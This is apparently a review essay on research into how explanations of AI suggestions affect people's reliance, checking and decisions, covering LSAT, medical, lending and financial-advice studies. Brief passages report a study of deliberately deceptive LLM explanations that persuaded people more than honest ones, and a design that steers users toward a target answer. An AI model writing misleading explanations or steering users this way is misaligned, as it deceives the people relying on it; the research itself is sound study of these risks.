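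Cohen and colleagues suggest that words suit a verbal problem, whereas people reading a puzzle explanation have to turn sentences back into shapes. The prompts differed too. For the LSAT, the researchers asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about every answer option, so students who doubted its choice could also read about the right answer. For the puzzles, they asked Claude only for the logic behind its best choice. The probabilities were also less informative on the LSAT, where ChatGPT often gave very high probabilities for wrong answers. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, they can't show which difference mattered.

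### More agreement without better decisions

The results of other experiments are closer to the puzzle result. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people judge whether a student would pass a class or whether someone's income was above a certain level. Participants saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw no explanation, and the others saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive one.

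Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, although the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to lower it. People who saw the neutral explanation followed the prediction significantly more often than people who saw none, so an explanation doesn't need persuasive wording to increase agreement. The most persuasive version had less effect, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off. An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the extra agreement was with wrong predictions, which would explain why it didn't make people more accurate.

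These explanations at least supported predictions the model had actually made. *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations written to mislead and found that they were more persuasive than honest ones among 589 participants.

A field experiment found a similar rise in agreement among people doing a real screening job. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 ideas. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 of the screeners were experts, and the ideas were entries to MIT Solve's 2024 health equity challenge. Some screeners worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject each idea, and some saw the recommendation with its reasons.

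Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendation, especially when it was to reject an idea. Adding explanations to the recommendations increased this compliance but did not improve decisions. The 2025 paper reports that screeners made better decisions with AI recommendations, explained or not, than without AI. However, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version as finding that only recommendations without explanations improved decisions. With explanations, screeners rejected more ideas that an independent panel of experts would have let through. The experiment measured quality by the panel's opinion, so it doesn't show whether the rejected ideas would have succeeded.

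One possible reason for the extra compliance is that an explanation makes a system seem competent and takes some responsibility off the user. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) examined this with 200 people, who judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. The AI was right half the time, and about half of the participants saw SHAP scores with its estimates. Afterwards, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI had seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome. The researchers compared these ratings with how often each person had switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one.

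In the study, among people who trusted the AI's competence equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it more transparent gave up fewer right answers (a coefficient of −0.255). But people who found the AI more transparent also tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible, and both of these went with giving up more right answers (0.428 together). Overall, greater perceived transparency went with giving up slightly more right answers (0.173).

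This is a plausible account of automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, but the evidence that explanations trigger it is weak. Only the explanations were assigned at random, so people may have rated the AI as competent because they had already followed it. Seeing the explanations had a correlation of only 0.105 with the number of right answers people gave up, which could well be due to chance in a group of this size.

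### Doctors with right and wrong advice

Professionals have more knowledge to help them recognize a bad suggestion. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 doctors working in dermatology, most of them fully trained. Each doctor first answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. The doctors then saw answers from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical texts. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, then gave a final answer of their own.

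With CORA's suggestions, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. They would have done better still by always following CORA, which the paper's counts imply was right in 644 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors' final answers were right in about 90% of the cases where CORA was right and about 34% of those where it was wrong.

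Their response to wrong advice depended heavily on whether they thought a source supported it:

| Situation | Desirable response | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right | Switch to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong | Keep own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The doctors had good reason to pay attention to the sources. On the 192 questions that three doctors had rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three saw support for its answer and 65.8% of the time when they did not. But when a wrong answer seemed well supported, most doctors who had been right changed their minds.

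The study does not show that the citations caused this. All the doctors saw citations, so there was no comparison group without them. The doctors also rated the sources after reading CORA's answer, and those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it. Few cases involved wrong advice.

Xu and colleagues assigned the type of explanation at random, which makes their skin study better evidence about cause. The 623 lay participants each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole, with an AI that was right on ten of them. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with their judgments without the AI:

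| Shown to lay people | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. Written explanations had the best overall result because the AI was usually right. On these figures, they would beat the prediction alone if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. However, most of the gain came from recognizing harmless moles, and average accuracy counts all errors equally, even though a missed melanoma is far worse than an unnecessary appointment.

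GPT-4V, a multimodal model, wrote the explanations to fit a separate image classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was right. In one case, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. Such features were often partly present in the images, so the explanations seemed plausible to people who didn't know how much irregularity is normal.

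The 153 primary care doctors in the study coped better with wrong advice, but their task was different. They had to name the disease without a list of options, and without AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Wrong advice could therefore lower their accuracy by at most 11.5 percentage points, while lay people started at about 70% and could fall much further. Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two groups directly. The written explanations may still have helped the doctors. Digital Health Insights reports that the doctors' confidence matched their accuracy better with the explanations, which could help a doctor decide when to refer a patient.

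### Whether the answer becomes cheaper to check

The main account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps only if it makes the answer easier to verify. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) attributes this finding to a survey by Fok and Weld. In most of the applications they examined, people using an AI with explanations did better than either the person or the AI alone (complementary performance) only when the explanation helped them verify the answer.

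In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task itself. In one earlier experiment, people could check an AI's answer to a reading task by doing the task themselves or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, and people accepted the AI's decision.

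Suppose a model answers that 8,051 is not a prime number. Finding a factor by hand takes a while, but if the explanation is that 83 × 97 = 8,051, anyone can confirm the answer with one multiplication. Now suppose a model predicts that a student will fail a class and explains that the student rarely studies. The reader can confirm the study hours in the data but still won't know whether the student will fail.

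Several results fit this account well. The explanations of grades, incomes, car prices and the promise of early-stage ideas gave people little to check the answer against, and they did not clearly improve decisions. An LSAT answer, by contrast, follows from a short text that the student can consult. The account also fits the experiments on sources, in which people rarely opened links but usually read evidence shown on the same page.

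The experts' explanations on the LSAT fit this pattern less well. They were also in words and no longer than two sentences per option, so they should have been easy to check, but the students who saw them were right only 55.5% of the time. The explanations may have been too short to show how the argument worked, but the study didn't test this.

The skin study is a more serious problem for the account, at least in its strict form. Lay people were more accurate with written explanations than with the bare prediction, even though they did worse when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose because they followed the AI more often and it was usually right, not because they got better at checking it. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy without making the AI's suggestions easier to verify. The account holds up better as a claim about what helps people tell good suggestions from bad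 ones.

Even an easy check serves that purpose only if its result differs between right and wrong answers, as it does with the multiplication, and the reader knows enough to interpret it. The doctors who used CORA had to judge every source, yet most of those who found support for a wrong answer gave up their own correct answer. Lay people could see whether the two halves of a mole matched, but harmless moles can be uneven too.

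Probabilities can show which answers need checking, but they don't make the checking easier. If people really did recover from more errors on the puzzles when they saw probabilities, that would be an example of such a warning helping.

The reasoning becomes circular if an explanation is called "easy to check" only because it helped. To avoid this, researchers could first measure how long people take to check each explanation and how often they reach the right conclusion, then use these measurements to predict the results of a separate experiment on decisions. None of the experiments with LSAT questions, grades, car prices or skin conditions did this.

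### Models in place of participants

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried replacing the participants with multimodal models. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) ran adapted versions of five earlier human studies on 14 models and checked whether the models' responses ranked the types of explanation in the same order as people's had. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse, averaged 0.65 over all five studies and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

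For the study of reliance, the average correlation was 0.67. Participants classified people's incomes from census data without AI advice, with advice and scores for the most important features, or with advice and two similar cases. They did best with the similar cases and worst with the feature scores. Four models reproduced this order exactly, and nine swapped two neighboring conditions, which gives a correlation of 0.5. With only three conditions, a random order would score at least 0.5 half the time, so one such result is weak evidence. That all 14 models reached at least 0.5 is stronger evidence, although models trained on similar data may make similar choices.

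Kenny and colleagues excluded a second reliance task, inferring occupations from short biographies, from their main analysis because the models did so well without help. This problem will likely grow as models improve, because a model that can already answer correctly is a poor substitute for a person who might be misled by bad advice. The reliance test also compared only overall accuracy, so it can't show whether models and people follow wrong suggestions in the same cases. In another of the five studies, on improving a classifier, two Claude models had a correlation of −0.5 with the human ranking.

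Kenny and colleagues suggest using models to compare many possible explanations cheaply, then testing the most promising ones with human participants.

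## Interfaces that prompt users to check a suggestion

An explanation that makes an answer easy to verify helps only if the user looks at it. Checking takes effort, so people often rely on surface cues, such as how fluent an answer sounds or whether the system has been right so far. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

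Some designers build interfaces that make users think before they accept a suggestion. The idea, called cognitive forcing, comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on a diagnosis.

### Answering first, or waiting

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied cognitive forcing to AI advice. They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

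- On demand: the advice stays hidden until the user clicks a button.
- Update: the user answers alone, then sees the advice and can change the answer.
- Wait: for 30 seconds, the user sees only a message that the AI is processing the image.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time if they saw the advice immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with a forcing design, but was 49% among people who answered the same questions without AI. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another.

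Across all the questions, however, accuracy at finding the ingredient was 57% with forcing and 56% without. Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered people's accuracy when the AI was right from about 72% to 67%. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that forcing made people warier of good advice too. If they behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90% of the time, forcing would lower their overall accuracy from about 66% to 63%.

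Forcing may also help some people more than others. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, only people who enjoy demanding thinking did significantly better with forcing when the AI was wrong. Both they and people who enjoy it less improved at finding the ingredient to replace.

Doctors who answer before seeing an AI's suggestion can still give up a correct answer after seeing it. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 participants, from final-year medical students to senior physicians, classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's suggestion before listening. The others answered alone and could revise their answer after seeing the suggestion. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but lowered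 its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the others. That block also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Only six participants reported noticing that the AI was getting worse. The initial answers of those who answered first stayed about as accurate throughout, but these participants lost confidence in them faster than they lost trust in the AI, and independent answers offer little protection if people abandon them when the AI disagrees.

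*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites another failure in a professional task. In a study with 373 participants, three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

### Questions instead of answers

A chatbot can also make users do more of the thinking by asking them questions. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and six restricted ones. One replied only with questions such as "Have you considered...?" Another made users draft their own response before it gave one. Of the other four, one required prompts of at least 20 words, one limited its replies to one sentence, one hid its reply unless the user held down four keys, and one hid its reply unless the user kept restarting a 15-second timer.

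Participants' recall of their own text averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the ordinary chatbot and about 0.78 with the one that only asked questions. But one participant, who already had an argument and wanted facts to support it, found the questions frustrating. Some people got around the restrictions. One reached 20 words by adding strings of repeated letters, and another did so by pasting in the chatbot's earlier replies. The study measured memory and the feeling of having written the text, not whether people caught errors.

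In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions help people find errors in an AI's plan and the draft based on it. Their 214 participants worked on five writing tasks, three of which had planted errors. Before the final review, some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some got no questions.

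People who were asked about assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than those who were asked what-if questions about changes, but not significantly less often than those who were asked nothing. Participants nevertheless found the what-if questions more helpful, and combining the two kinds brought no extra benefit. A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, links the assumption questions to *less* accurate feedback than no questions. That analysis also reverses the effect of the planted errors, so the researchers may have coded accuracy backwards. Until someone resolves this, the study is weak evidence for either kind of question.

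Leaving gaps in an explanation is another way to make users think. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with none, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the view that explanations help by making answers easier to verify.

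### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

A system could also adapt its explanations to how much the user trusts it at that moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason tested this on lay people answering school science questions and doctors making diagnoses from written descriptions of symptoms. Each participant answered 30 problems in the sequential set-up, first alone and then again after seeing a simulated AI's answer and confidence score. After each final choice, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

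Doctors' trust strongly predicted whether they accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore varied the explanation according to the participant's trust. If trust was below 5, the participant saw three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. If it was above 8, they saw a counter-explanation with one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. For example, it might say that the symptoms point to bronchitis but another illness is possible. GPT-4o wrote both kinds of text. Each condition had 30 lay people or 20 doctors.

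The table compares these explanations with no explanation when trust was low or high and the participant and the AI had initially disagreed. Inappropriate reliance is the sum of the overreliance and underreliance rates. The ranges cover three settings: doctors, lay people with a well-calibrated AI, and lay people with an overconfident AI.

| Explanation | Shown when trust was | Inappropriate reliance | Accuracy |
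|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting | Below 5 | 9–38% lower | 10–19% higher |
| Counter-explanation | Above 8 | 19–36% lower | 8–20% higher |

The improvements across all disagreements were generally smaller, because the AI worked as usual the rest of the time. Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Counter-explanations also helped less when people always saw them, and with the overconfident AI they made high-trust decisions worse.

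Pauses gave mixed results in a test on science questions. Making people with high trust in the AI wait ten seconds before their final choice reduced inappropriate reliance. Showing people with low trust the message "AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice did not help, and the message was untrue because the AI did no extra reasoning.

The approach also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, in a test with 60 people. The model answered each question ten times, and the system presented the most common answer. Its counter-explanation was the reasoning from an attempt that reached the other answer. This raised accuracy from 58.4% to 67.8% at moments of low or high trust. But if the model makes the same mistake in all ten attempts, the system has no opposing argument to show.

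The main practical problem is knowing how much the user trusts the AI without asking after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the course of the interaction. One method kept a running score:

τₜ = *r* · (2*a*ₜ − 1) + (1 − *r*) · τₜ₋₁

Here *a*ₜ is 1 if the AI's latest answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *r* is the weight of that answer. If *r* is 0.3 and the score starts at 0, a right answer raises it to 0.3. A wrong answer then lowers it to −0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = −0.09. The best of five methods correlated at only 0.51 with the trust people reported, and none detected moments of low or high trust well. The running score also requires the right answer after each decision, which is rarely available to a chatbot. High trust may also be justified if the AI is much better than the user at the task.

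### Choosing which arguments to show

*From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapted GPT-4's arguments about an AI model's prediction to their likely effect on the user's decision. Participants judged whether someone earned more than $50,000, using predictions that were right 76% of the time, or whether a defendant would reoffend, using predictions that were right 62% of the time. For each fact about the person, such as education or age, GPT-4 described how that fact might have contributed to the prediction. In an experiment with 284 people, showing these arguments all at once or one by one in random order did not significantly improve decisions.

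The researchers then built a system that chose which arguments to show users. It combined the AI's prediction with an estimate of what people would answer alone to get a target answer, which was usually more accurate than either. It used data on earlier participants to pick the arguments most likely to lead the user to that answer, and stopped when no further argument would help.

They tested the system with 447 people on income cases and 397 on reoffending cases, divided among six conditions. Participants who saw selected arguments followed wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw no arguments or saw them presented in other ways. These participants were also significantly more accurate than people who saw the arguments in random order, and they read fewer arguments per case (2.99 instead of 4.88 for income, and 2.50 instead of 4.71 for reoffending). Their gain in accuracy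 over people who saw only the AI's prediction was significant for income but not for reoffending.

This design improves decisions by steering people rather than helping them check the AI's suggestion. In the income task, 64% of the selected arguments supported the AI's prediction when it matched the target answer, compared with 11% when it did not. Li and colleagues warn that someone could use the same method to push judges towards harsher decisions about certain groups. If the target answer is more accurate than the AI's prediction, the system could simply show it to the user.

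### A button for checking

A less intrusive option is to put a verification tool next to the answer. Liao and Sundar tested this in *Chat but Verify* with 477 people, who each asked a supposed health assistant one question. The assistant always gave false information, in either a more or a less conversational style. Each participant saw a small warning icon, a verification button they had to click, an optional verification button, or nothing extra.

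*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, describes an experiment in which assistants gave people false answers, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People trusted the more conversational assistant more. A warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a verification button. Nearly half of those for whom the button was optional used it. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether verification makes people more discerning or just more suspicious.

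The effect of optional tools also depends on who chooses to use them. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on three. Participants could also consult other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Some people always checked and others never did, and this depended more on their existing attitudes to chatbots than on the answer. Some who always checked rejected correct answers because they wrongly assumed the questions were too hard for the chatbot. A warm conversational style made people more likely to agree with wrong answers.

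### When a forced check is worth its time

Forced checks reach people who would never click an optional button, but they slow everyone down. In Chen and Gero's study, people took an average of 3.15 minutes to write a paragraph with the ordinary chatbot. The version that only asked questions added 2.96 minutes, and the one that required long prompts added 3.41. On average, people took longer with each of the six restricted chatbots than without AI.

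Annoyance can also undo the benefit of these prompts. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* expects consumers to abandon systems that demand mental effort, even if those systems would improve their decisions. Professionals may tolerate more effort, but *Who Does What?* notes that repeated prompts can cause "alert fatigue" among physicians.

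A forced check is worth its time if

(1 − *p*) · *c* · *L* > *p* · *d* · *M* + *t*

As before, *p* is the share of suggestions that are correct. The check raises error recovery by *c* and lowers the agreement rate by *d*. *L* is the cost of a missed error, *M* is the cost of rejecting a correct suggestion, and *t* is the cost of the check itself.

Suppose a clerk uses a model to assign 1,000 invoices to budgets, and the model gets 900 right. (These numbers are invented.) A forced check takes one minute per invoice. With it, the clerk corrects 40 more of the 100 errors but also changes 9 of the 900 right answers to wrong ones, so the check prevents 31 mistakes overall. If each mistake takes an hour to fix later, the check takes 1,000 minutes and saves 1,860. It saves time overall as long as it takes less than 1.86 minutes per invoice.

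With a model that gets 980 invoices right, the same check would correct 8 errors and introduce about 10, so it would do harm even if it took no time, unless missed errors were much worse than needless changes.

Checking only the doubtful cases can also change the result. If a confidence score flagged 200 of the 1,000 invoices, including 15 of the 20 errors, the clerk would correct 6 errors and introduce about 2. The checking would take 200 minutes and save roughly 250. If the score were no better than chance, those 200 invoices would contain only about 4 errors, and checking them would waste the clerk's time.

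## Acting on a suggestion: alternatives, changes and next steps

A user can check a suggestion, find it correct and still not know what to do with it. Since 2023, Singapore General Hospital has used a machine-learning tool called CARES-ML to predict which surgical patients will die within 30 days or need more than 24 hours of intensive care. Thai and Lum (2026), in *Adoption and Acceptability of a Machine Learning–Based Risk Assessment Algorithm (CARES-ML)*, interviewed 27 nurses and clinicians who had used it. These users saw promise in it for ambiguous cases, but found the directions for acting on its output unclear and felt that a generic risk score added little to their own judgment. A chatbot's answer can also leave a user unsure what to do, though CARES-ML is not itself a language model.

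An explanation is actionable if it helps the user decide what to do next. Suppose someone has $5,000 in savings and owes $4,000 on a credit card, and a model suggests paying off $3,000 now. To act on this sensibly, they need to know:

- Which options the model rejected, and why. Keeping all the savings would leave the whole debt growing at 22% a year while the savings earn 4%. Paying off everything would leave only $1,000 for emergencies.
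- Which facts would change the suggestion. Someone who expects to lose their job may need to keep more cash.
- Which steps follow. They might make the payment this week, stop using the card and pay off the remaining $1,000 over the next few months.
- When to ask a human. If they can't make the minimum payments, they should talk to a debt adviser.

People often mention rejected options when they explain their own decisions. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), participants frequently justified a diagnosis by ruling out others. The ChatGPT explanations that helped students with LSAT questions also covered every answer option. A model's reasons for rejecting an option may be as unfaithful as its other self-explanations, but the user can still check the facts it gives, such as the interest rates of two options.

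The facts that would change a suggestion matter especially in advice about money. *AI Financial Advice* simulated what would happen if people followed GPT-5.2's advice throughout their lives. They would build larger savings buffers and invest more widely in diversified funds. However, MIT Sloan reports that the chatbots in this research adjusted less well to shocks such as unemployment, and that more structured prompts improved their advice. The person with the credit card debt should therefore mention any doubts about their job without waiting for the model to ask. Experts quoted in Bisaha's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) also think that AI can get the fundamentals of personal finance right but may struggle with nuanced questions.

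Human judgment matters more when a system can carry out its own suggestion. In *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, Liu and Liu (2026) distinguish advising a clinician from preparing an action that is ready to execute. A system that only suggests a new drug dose leaves the doctor to write the order. If the system prepares the order, Liu and Liu want the doctor to give explicit, informed authorization for that particular patient before it goes out. To be informed, the doctor would need to see at least the old dose, the new one and the reason for the change.

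### The smallest change that would alter a decision

Someone whose loan application has failed mainly wants to know how to succeed next time. Algorithmic recourse is the smallest feasible change that would alter a decision:

δ* = argmin *c*(δ), over all δ in *F*, subject to *f*(*x* + δ) = "approve"

Here *x* describes the applicant, δ is a change to that description, and *F* is the set of changes the applicant can actually make. The function *c* measures the effort a change takes, and *f* is the lender's decision rule.

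Suppose a lender computes a score by taking the applicant's income, subtracting 1.5 times their existing debt and subtracting half the amount they want to borrow, all in thousands of dollars. It approves scores of at least 15. An applicant who earns $40,000, owes $12,000 and asks for $20,000 scores 40 − 18 − 10 = 12, three points too few. Suppose also that, for each $1,000, earning more takes 5 units of effort, paying off debt takes 2 and borrowing less takes 1:

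| Change | Points gained | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Earn $3,000 more a year | 3 | 15 |
| Pay off $2,000 of debt | 3 | 4 |
| Borrow $6,000 less | 3 | 6 |

The best recourse is to pay off $2,000 of debt. If the applicant has only $1,000 to spare, that change is no longer in *F*, and the best option is to pay off $1,000 and borrow $3,000 less, which gains the same three points for 5 units of effort.

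According to *Imaginative Thought*, more than several hundred algorithms generate counterfactual explanations. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes a typical approach, which looks for a case as close as possible to the original whose prediction is close to the desired one. People cannot always act on the result. *Beyond the Black Box*, a review of AI in neurosurgery, gives the example of a patient whose predicted outcome would be favorable if they were ten years younger. This may help a surgeon understand the prediction, but it gives the patient no recourse.

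Changing a prediction also may not change what happens. In lending, the model's output determines who gets the loan, so an applicant who changes a rejection to an approval gets it. But a medical model might predict a higher risk for people who take a certain heart drug because sicker people take it. Stopping the drug would lower the predicted risk but could harm the patient.

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application and recommends approval or refusal. It recommends refusing one applicant, with the advice that paying off $1,000 of debt would be enough for approval. But language models are poor at predicting which small changes would reverse their own answers, so the applicant could pay off the $1,000, apply again and get the same recommendation.

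The lender could have caught this by running the changed application through the same model several times before showing the advice. Even then, the advice would hold only until the lender changed the model or its instructions. An unrelated chatbot doesn't have the lender's rule, so it may give an applicant sensible general advice about credit, but it can't determine what would change this particular decision.

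### Acting without understanding more

Advice can change what people do without improving their understanding of the subject. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) starts from the puzzle that people's expectations about inflation affect their spending less than standard economic models predict. One possible reason is that people who expect prices to rise don't know whether to buy a car now, pay down the mortgage or move their savings.

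In July 2026, the researchers randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups. One group learned the past inflation rate, another talked with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their spending and saving, a third did both, and a control group did neither. The inflation figures shifted people's expectations and the conversation gave them advice, so the researchers could compare how strongly expectations affected spending with and without the advice.

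Participants mostly asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally recommended cutting back. This advice changed how participants' expectations affected their planned and actual spending. But the conversation left their uncertainty, their narratives about inflation and their understanding of economic concepts largely unchanged.

Five minutes is a short time to learn economics, and people who ask for help with a budget may not want a lesson. The results also don't show that the advice was good, since an expected rise in prices can be a reason to buy something sooner. The lack of understanding may matter more later. A household that cut back because an assistant recommended it may not know whether to continue once inflation falls.

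*Generative AI and Retail Investment* (Baldinger, 2026) provides better evidence that AI advice can improve financial decisions, using trading records from an American investment platform. After investors started using the platform's AI assistant, their investment in index funds rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to individual stocks. The expected return they lost through poor diversification fell by 0.43 percentage points on average, or about $215 a year on a portfolio of $50,000. For the least diversified portfolios, it fell by 1.01 points. Investors chose when to start using the assistant, so some may already have been planning to diversify. Trading records also can't show whether investors understood why diversification helps.

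Decisions about when to follow an AI can improve in the same way. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 272 participants received information about an AI's performance in one of five forms. Seeing the AI's overall accuracy did not help them decide better, but seeing its record on earlier cases similar to the current one did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident. The participants did not report understanding the system any better, although people are not very good at judging their own understanding.

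An explanation can also make people more willing to act on a suggestion by making it more appealing. In *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2026), 759 Americans marked which films they had seen and then received a recommendation for one they hadn't. Some got no explanation, others a generic one about the film, and others a contextualized one that linked the film to ones they had watched. The contextualized explanations strengthened people's intention to watch the film. People also rated them higher on cognitive needs, including whether the text helped them understand what the recommendation was based on.

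These ratings do not show that people understood the recommendation better. For the contextualized texts, Feng and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to highlight how the film appealed to the user's viewing history, so it would probably have found a connection in any case. The history recorded which films people had seen but not which they had liked, so a text could recommend a film because it resembled one the reader hated. People rated from 1 to 7 how willing they were to watch the film, and the study did not check whether they watched it.

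Willingness to act also differs from trust. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, patients considered scenarios in which a doctor worked alone, with a risk calculator or with AI. They trusted the doctor working alone most but preferred decisions made with the calculator. More of them were likely to take the recommended action when the doctor used the calculator than when the doctor used AI.

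### What doctors and patients want to know

The same suggestion may need different explanations for a doctor and a patient. A news article, *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports on a study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual reasoning. This would make sense if patients mainly want to know what they could change. These are only satisfaction ratings, though, and people who are ill may respond differently from people imagining that they are.

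Clinicians and the people who build these systems also have different priorities. Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalyzed interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing work, whereas the experts emphasized technical characteristics and performance figures more.

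In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), developers gave clinicians a system that predicted an infant's risk of cerebral palsy without explaining its predictions, then waited to see what the clinicians would ask. The developers had expected questions about how the system worked internally, but the clinicians wanted to compare its prediction with their own judgment. In one case, the clinicians were confident that an infant showed no signs of the condition, and the system put the risk at 8%. They went straight to the 30 seconds of the recording where the system had indicated a higher risk and compared what they saw with what it had detected.

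Clinicians may look at an explanation mainly because they disagree with the AI. One clinician in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open the explanation only if the AI's assessment of a patient's risk differed from their own. This saves time, but a doctor who works this way will not check the explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake. Clinicians in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* thought that junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff, and that a difficult diagnosis called for more explanation than allocating a bed.

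Patients also use AI to understand their doctors' suggestions. Participants in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* used AI to put brief or technical explanations into plainer language. Some also took agreement between the AI and the doctor as confirmation. One person with persistent stomach pain suspected a virus, but both the AI and the doctor pointed to recent eating habits as the more likely cause, and their agreement made the person more willing to accept the diagnosis. Such agreement is weaker evidence if the patient has already told the AI what the doctor thinks, since that can sway its answer.

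### When there is no right answer to check

Many suggestions are about choices that have no verifiable right answer, such as whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging such a recommendation by how widely it holds. They call this its warrant and estimate it by asking the model variations of the question:

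| Test | Example | Result if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same prompt, ten times | No warrant |
| Change only the presentation | Tablet before laptop, or "Which is worse?" | No warrant |
| Narrow the question | Engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Broaden or shift the question | High-school students | Basic warrant |

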